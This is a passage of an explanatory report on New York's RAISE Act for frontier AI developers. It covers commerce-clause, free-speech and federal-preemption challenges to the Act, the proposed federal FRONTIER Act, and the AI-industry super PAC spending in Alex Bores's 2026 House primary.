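Courts are strictest with laws that favor local businesses. The RAISE Act does not, because it imposes the same duties on a developer in Manhattan as on one in San Francisco.

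A challenger would more likely argue that New York is regulating the whole country. Few developers would train one model for New York and another for everyone else, so a safety framework written to comply with the Act will describe how the company handles a model used in all 50 states. The New York State Legislature's text addresses this objection in section 1425, which limits the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. New York could not demand a report on a model that a California company developed and used only in California.

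The controlling case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the farms were in other states, and producers said the law would force them to change how they raised pigs for the whole country. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, holding that large effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid. New York can similarly argue that it is setting conditions for products sold to its own residents.

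An older case helps the developers more. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law on indecent material online, partly because a website operator in another state could not reliably keep New Yorkers out. However, AI companies can now limit access by account and location, and *Ross* has since weakened arguments based only on effects in other states. The Act's quarterly summary requirement may be more vulnerable. Once a model is available in New York, its developer must tell the state about any assessment of the risks from using it internally, even if that use is entirely in California.

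A court could also apply *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which invalidates a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The companies already prepare similar documents for California, so New York's additional burden is mainly registration, fees and faster incident reports. The companies could reply that the local benefit is also small, because few events qualify for a report. But the two states' rules don't contradict each other. A company that reports an incident to both states within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

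### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is probably a more serious threat to parts of the Act. Under the lenient test from *Zauderer*, which Judge Rakoff applied to New York's pricing notice, a state can require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion. The Court limited the test to information about a business's own services, but said it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

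Some of the Act's requirements fit *Zauderer* easily because they cover plain facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. Others involve judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which developers disagree about.

Opponents could point to *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case about a California law that required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the law probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. New York's requirement that companies explain how they define and handle catastrophic risk is similar in form.

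But the content is different, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent concerns the safety of the company's own product. New York also does not make the company adopt any particular view of the danger. *X Corp.* does not bind judges in New York, and one might uphold the duty to publish test results but have doubts about requiring companies to publish their reasoning, since the state could ask to see it confidentially.

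The rule against misleading statements raises a separate free-speech problem. A state can punish false advertising, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection merely because they are false. A chief executive's newspaper essay about AI risk is closer to public debate than to advertising. New York could reduce the risk of losing in court by enforcing the rule mainly against claims made to customers and investors.

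### Conflict with federal law

Federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress has taken over the entire subject. All three arguments require a federal law, and as of October 2026 there was no comprehensive one on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). In June, Trump set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, but a company can take part in it and still send New York its reports.

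Even a federal safety rule might not displace a stricter state one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue under state law over a drug's inadequate warning label, which federal officials had approved. The manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law.

In a draft statement, the FTC argues that a state law conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices if it makes an AI company give customers distorted answers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC were right, its theory would hardly affect the RAISE Act, which does not tell companies what their models should answer. A company might promise in its framework that its model will refuse questions about pathogens, but the model would not be giving a false answer by refusing.

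The FCC's assignment is closer to New York's law, because a national reporting standard would cover the same subject. But the FCC may lack the authority to override state law with one. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The federal appeals court that covers New York applied this principle in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024) and upheld a state law requiring cheap internet plans for poor households. The FCC had no power to set those prices, so it could not stop New York from setting them. An AI developer could argue that the FCC has authority over chatbots because they run over communications networks, but so does almost every online service, and a court would probably want clearer permission from Congress.

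The amended Act avoids one direct conflict by excluding risks from the federal government's lawful activity. If the military lawfully used a frontier model in a weapon, the model's developer would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk under New York law.

### Reporting under a federal standard

New York's lawmakers anticipated that the federal government might create its own system for reporting AI incidents. Section 1422 of the amended Act sets out how DIGIT can let developers use that system in place of New York's:

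1. The federal government issues a law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting. It must be substantially equivalent to New York's rule or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to New York.
2. DIGIT may adopt a regulation designating that federal standard. It can decline to do so.
3. A developer that wants to use the standard declares this to DIGIT.
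4. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, it also meets New York's reporting duty. It must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government.
5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates New York law.
6. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or DIGIT revokes the designation. DIGIT must revoke it if the standard no longer meets the conditions in the first step.

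The fifth step could make a developer hesitate to choose the federal standard. Suppose a federal agency required companies to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. New York's rule does not require that. But a developer that had chosen the federal standard and then concealed such a theft would also violate New York's Act, and a large developer could face a state penalty.

Because a guidance document can qualify, a developer could also make a voluntary federal standard binding by choosing it. If the agency later extended its deadline from 72 hours to 30 days, DIGIT would probably have to revoke the designation, and the developer would again have to follow New York's rule.

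The arrangement covers only incident reports. A large developer would still have to register, pay fees, publish its framework and send quarterly summaries. As of December 4, 2026, there was no sign of a federal standard that DIGIT could designate.

### The case against a patchwork

The policy argument for preemption does not depend on winning any of these cases. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, said at a panel on December 1 that the aim should be a consistent standard across all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that he cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do so. He also warned that small companies could withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. The super PAC network Leading the Future also supports a single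 federal standard.

His example shows a real problem, but it comes from online safety law. New York's and California's frontier laws are close copies, and a small company that trains no frontier models has no duties under either. Crowell & Moring concluded that these two laws and Illinois's had created a de facto national standard for reporting by the most advanced developers.

CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity and concerns state AI laws in general, so it gives little indication of what the RAISE Act costs.

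The patchwork argument may become stronger. Illinois already requires audits that New York does not. If California broadens its definition of a reportable incident, as OpenAI has asked, companies will need different procedures for California and New York. They might then have to report a theft of model weights to California but not to New York.

Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker, told the same panel that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the RAISE Act covers. Butler agreed that a federal law could bring consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

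### Federal bills after the November elections

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for national AI legislation, asking it to preempt some state AI laws while preserving state powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and procurement, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee postponed work on a package of AI bills in July because members could not reach a bipartisan agreement.

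The House bill closest to New York's law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on July 23 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as New York's.

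The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In that respect it is stronger than the amended RAISE Act, which gives no one the power to stop a model's release because the model is dangerous.

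In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Two of these three areas make up most of New York's law. The effect on the RAISE Act would depend partly on what "new" means. The Act might survive if the word refers to obligations that states enact later, but much of it could fall if the word refers to obligations beyond the federal ones.

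On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she had not released the full text and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Even a federal law that set only a minimum standard would leave courts with hard comparisons. Suppose it gave companies 15 days to report an incident but counted the theft of model weights as an incident even when no one was injured. New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, but its definition of an incident would be narrower. A court that compared the laws clause by clause could keep New York's deadline and apply the federal definition, while a court that compared the two systems as a whole might displace New York's reporting rules entirely.

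The elections made the floor more likely to pass the House and a broad ban on state laws less likely. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, which takes 60 votes, and more to override a veto by Trump. The current Congress's unfinished bills expire in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act just as New York's law takes effect.

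## Why did AI investors campaign against the bill's sponsor, and what came of it?

By November 2025, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was running for the U.S. House of Representatives while the bill awaited Hochul's decision. That month Leading the Future, a political network funded by AI investors and executives, began campaigning to defeat him. It spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor AI regulation spent more than twice as much to elect him. He lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, by four percentage points to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

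### Bores and the 12th district

Bores is a computer scientist with a graduate degree from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). He worked for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. Newsday (2026) reported that he quit during Trump's first term, citing concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement. He joined the Assembly in 2023, representing part of the Upper East Side.

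The congressional seat opened when Jerry Nadler, a member of the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. His district, New York's 12th, covers the middle of Manhattan and is one of the most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the general election.

Bores campaigned largely on AI policy. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety testing for frontier models, and government contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April 2026 he added a proposal to tax AI use and shares in frontier AI companies to fund direct payments to the public. His proposal for independent testing went further than the RAISE Act, from which he and Gounardes had cut the outside audit a year earlier.

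### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with several related organizations. It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its affiliate Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and its affiliate American Mission spends on Republican ones. A nonprofit in the network, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, lead the network.

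Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the super PAC network $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Ron Conway, the investor who had opposed the RAISE Act. The reported gifts linked to OpenAI came from the Brockmans, not the company, though people often called the network OpenAI's super PAC.

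The network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million in its federal filing. The larger figure probably includes pledges and money for the affiliates and the nonprofit.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its leaders describe this as support for regulation by Congress. After the primary, Vlasto said the network would back policymakers who would pass a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". He named goals for the framework, such as protecting children and winning a race against China, but no specific rules.

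The network borrowed its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC where Vlasto had been a spokesperson. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Other politicians could see what might happen to them if they opposed the industry.

### The reasons for opposing Bores

When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, it may have hoped to influence Hochul's decision on the RAISE Act, as Bores suspected. That motive no longer applied after she signed the bill in December. Newsday reported that the network had opposed the original text but accepted the amended version. The network still kept spending against Bores and called his views extreme.

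The network's spending after December may have been meant to keep a member who would write stricter federal rules out of Congress, to warn other politicians, or both. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that had lobbied against the RAISE Act, said such committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned for the bill, said the network sought to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Their agreement carries some weight because they disagree about AI regulation, but neither speaks for the network.

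Vlasto, speaking for Leading the Future, said instead that Anthropic and its allies were trying to buy Bores a seat in Congress, and that the network had predicted this from the start. But the network's own attack brought in some of that money. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, said he decided to help Bores as a direct result of what he called "OpenAI's threats" against candidates who favored regulation.

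Kovacevich also thought that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. That claim fits California, where Anthropic endorsed legislation, better than New York, where it had no official position on the RAISE Act when the bill passed.

### What the advertisements attacked

In late 2025, the network advertised against the RAISE Act. Transformer reported that in the campaign for the House seat, the network then ran advertisements criticizing Bores for having worked at Palantir, accepting donations from Palantir employees, and receiving support from rival committees.

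The Palantir attack was about technology but not AI safety, and was awkward for a network that had taken money from one of Palantir's founders. It made tactical sense, though, because many voters in a heavily Democratic district were likely to dislike Palantir's work on immigration enforcement, while an attack on AI safety rules might have reminded them of something they liked about Bores.

The argument about rival committees had more to do with AI, and other candidates adopted it. Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores, "You’re in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Bores answered that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who did not.

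The advertisements mostly did not discuss the RAISE Act, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters liked the law. Someone who turned against Bores over Palantir may still have supported it.

### The committees that supported Bores

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First, a network created to counter Leading the Future. It favors stricter AI regulation and also has a separate arm for each party. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC paid for most of the advertising supporting Bores. The related nonprofit is Public First Action.

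Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later put the group's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But Anthropic stipulated that its money could not pay for election activity, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network.

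The restriction matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money for a nonprofit's research and lobbying can free other donors' money for elections. Carson told Newsday that his organization had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything, and denied that it was the company's tool. That was enough to cover everything the network spent on Bores. Anthropic probably strengthened the campaign for him, but the record does not support the charge that it bought him.

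Two smaller committees also supported Bores. Larsen funded one, You Can Push Back. The other, DREAM NYC, got its money from AI workers and from people connected with AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign, within the legal limits on individual donations.

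### What each side spent

The table shows outside spending in the primary. Stan is the source for spending against Bores, Transformer for spending in his support, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* for Lasher. Scripps News and Sledge checked the main AI totals against Federal Election Commission records.

| Committee | Source of money | Purpose | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
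| Think Big | Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network | Elect Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and AI safety donors | Elect Bores | $2.5 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | $10 million |

The four AI-related committees spent about $27 million, or roughly $250 for every vote cast. By June 3, Bores's own campaign had spent about $1.9 million and Lasher's about $1.6 million.

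Press totals for spending on the race differ mainly because reporters counted different committees on different dates. Before the vote, Newsday reported that $7.6 million had been spent against Bores and more than $10 million for him. NOTUS counted only the Public First network and reported about $13 million, while Rogelberg included the smaller committees and reported $19 million.

In November, Stan and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* both put Public First's own spending on Bores at $15 million. Sledge had earlier found $21.3 million from the two main networks in federal records, and subtracting Think Big's share leaves about $13 million for Public First. The higher figure may come from the group's own accounts, which NDTV Profit used for its overall total.

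After his defeat, Bores also said that AI "oligarchs" had spent more than $10 million against him (quoted in Moore, 2026, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*). The filings do not support that figure. By his own account they had pledged $10 million at the start, but they spent about $8 million.

### The result

Early reports had most of the vote but not all of it. The final count was:

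| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher won by 4,303 votes. In November he took about 77% of the vote against the Republican, Caroline Shinkle. He joins the House on January 3, 2027.

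### Why Bores lost

Most of the Democratic establishment supported Lasher. He had worked for Nadler, for Hochul as her director of policy, and for Bloomberg when Bloomberg was mayor, and all three endorsed him. Nadler's endorsement mattered especially on the Upper West Side, which was Nadler's political base and where Lasher held his Assembly seat. The $10 million from the Bloomberg-backed super PAC was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

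Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably. He also did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly. Bores won younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Lasher's endorsements and name could explain that pattern, but the attacks on Bores could also have cost him votes among his neighbors.

Leading the Future's advertisements changed the result if they persuaded only about 2,150 people, or 2% of those who voted, to choose Lasher instead of Bores. Nobody has published evidence on whether they did.

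Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which had supported the RAISE Act, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He also took the network's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. That is weak evidence, since the network might equally have kept quiet because the winner also favored AI regulation, or because boasting about AI money had become unwise.

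Odds on Kalshi, a betting market, partly support Calvin. Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates faded or withdrew. Lasher was therefore the favorite before Leading the Future had spent much, and he remained so afterward.

The effect of the attack ads is harder to judge from the polls. Three surveys taken between late February and early March put Bores at 11%, 20% and 11%, too wide a range to measure the effect of a few weeks' advertising. In mid-May an Emerson College poll had him at 20% and Lasher at 22%, with 32% undecided. Bores had clearly become a leading candidate by then, but he had benefited from free press coverage and millions of dollars in friendly advertising. Both resulted at least partly from the attacks, so their effects cannot be separated from those of the attacks themselves.

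Lasher's connections and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain a four-point win in an open seat. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him known and attracting donors, but they may also have hurt him with voters who saw the advertisements. Moore reasonably left open which effect was larger.

### What the winner thinks about AI

Leading the Future defeated Bores, the RAISE Act's main author in the Assembly, but the winner, Lasher, was one of the bill's co-sponsors. Transformer reported that Lasher also supported a national moratorium on building data centers, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and wage insurance, which partly replaces lost income when workers have to take lower-paid jobs. In an interview during the campaign, Bores could not name a policy they disagreed on.

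In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, but this slightly overstates the similarity. Lasher's published commitments overlap with Bores's but do not include Bores's tax on AI companies, and Lasher gave AI less attention than Bores did.

Even Public First said it could accept Lasher. Carson told Newsday before the vote, "We win either way." But he was spending millions of dollars on the race, so he evidently thought the difference between the two men mattered. Kovacevich suggested that it mattered because Public First wanted to be able to claim it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

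The practical difference for New York's law may be small. Lasher will be in the House when it takes up federal preemption again, and to support it he would have to vote to displace a state law he co-sponsored.

### AI money in other 2026 races

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge, and about 42% of it went to Bores's race. Transformer reported in June that Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. In other races, it bought ads supporting candidates it hoped would be friendly.

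Leading the Future had a high win rate, but it mostly chose candidates who were already expected to win. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two of the races it had entered still uncalled. Public First won 10 of 17. White's *Election results*, which combined AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in its election-night tally, found that their money met its goal in 80 of 88 seats in the primaries. A group that gives mainly to favorites will usually win most of its races, whether or not its advertising changes any votes.

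Leading the Future did badly in the closer races. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

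*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked the Democrats' victories to voters' anger over data centers. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign", and Carson said Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centers "can't help you". Both men had reasons to read the results this way, but Democrats won across the country in 2026, and most Republicans the AI committees backed lost, including those supported by Public First. If a candidate's position on AI had been decisive, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

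Surveys also differ on how much AI influenced voters. In an exit poll reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it was rising fast. Because the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, the 56% could include voters who were worried about electricity bills and had no view on catastrophic risk.

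Sherrod Brown, the senator whose defeat had been the model for the attack on Bores, won a Senate seat again in November.

### Did the campaign deter legislators?

One defeat in Manhattan cannot show whether the strategy deters other legislators, because its main effect would be bills that are never introduced, and nobody keeps a record of those. The race could also either discourage or encourage other politicians from sponsoring AI regulation. The bill's sponsor faced $8 million in attacks and lost, but he also received $19 million in support and went from an outsider to a close second.

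A cautious state legislator might give more weight to the first lesson. Bores was running for Congress in the country's media capital, and donors on both sides treated his race as a test. Someone running for a state senate seat in a small city could not count on that much help. Kovacevich said it was hard to see another battle like this one coming.

The visible evidence still mostly suggests that the campaign against Bores did not deter other politicians from supporting AI regulation. Gounardes introduced the stricter RAISE Act 2.0 four months after Bores lost, with a new Assembly sponsor. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had withdrawn his AI bill under White House pressure, won his state Senate primary the same week Bores lost, after criticizing AI super PACs. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in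 Congress with help from Public First.

These politicians had all committed to regulation before the primary, so they were the least likely to be frightened by it. The number of new sponsors in the 2027 legislative sessions will be a better test of whether it frightened legislators. The earlier fall in the number of states passing AI laws is weak evidence, because it covers a period that was nearly all before the primary.

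Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said in October that he would not give again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan, and plans to spend again in 2028.

Leading the Future may gain more from the candidates it helped elect than from opposing the bill's sponsor. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, and that any "failed candidate" who was serious about it should build a broad coalition. A group that wants to weaken a bill needs far fewer allies than one that wants to pass it. But the candidates Leading the Future backed have made no binding promise. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican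 who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.
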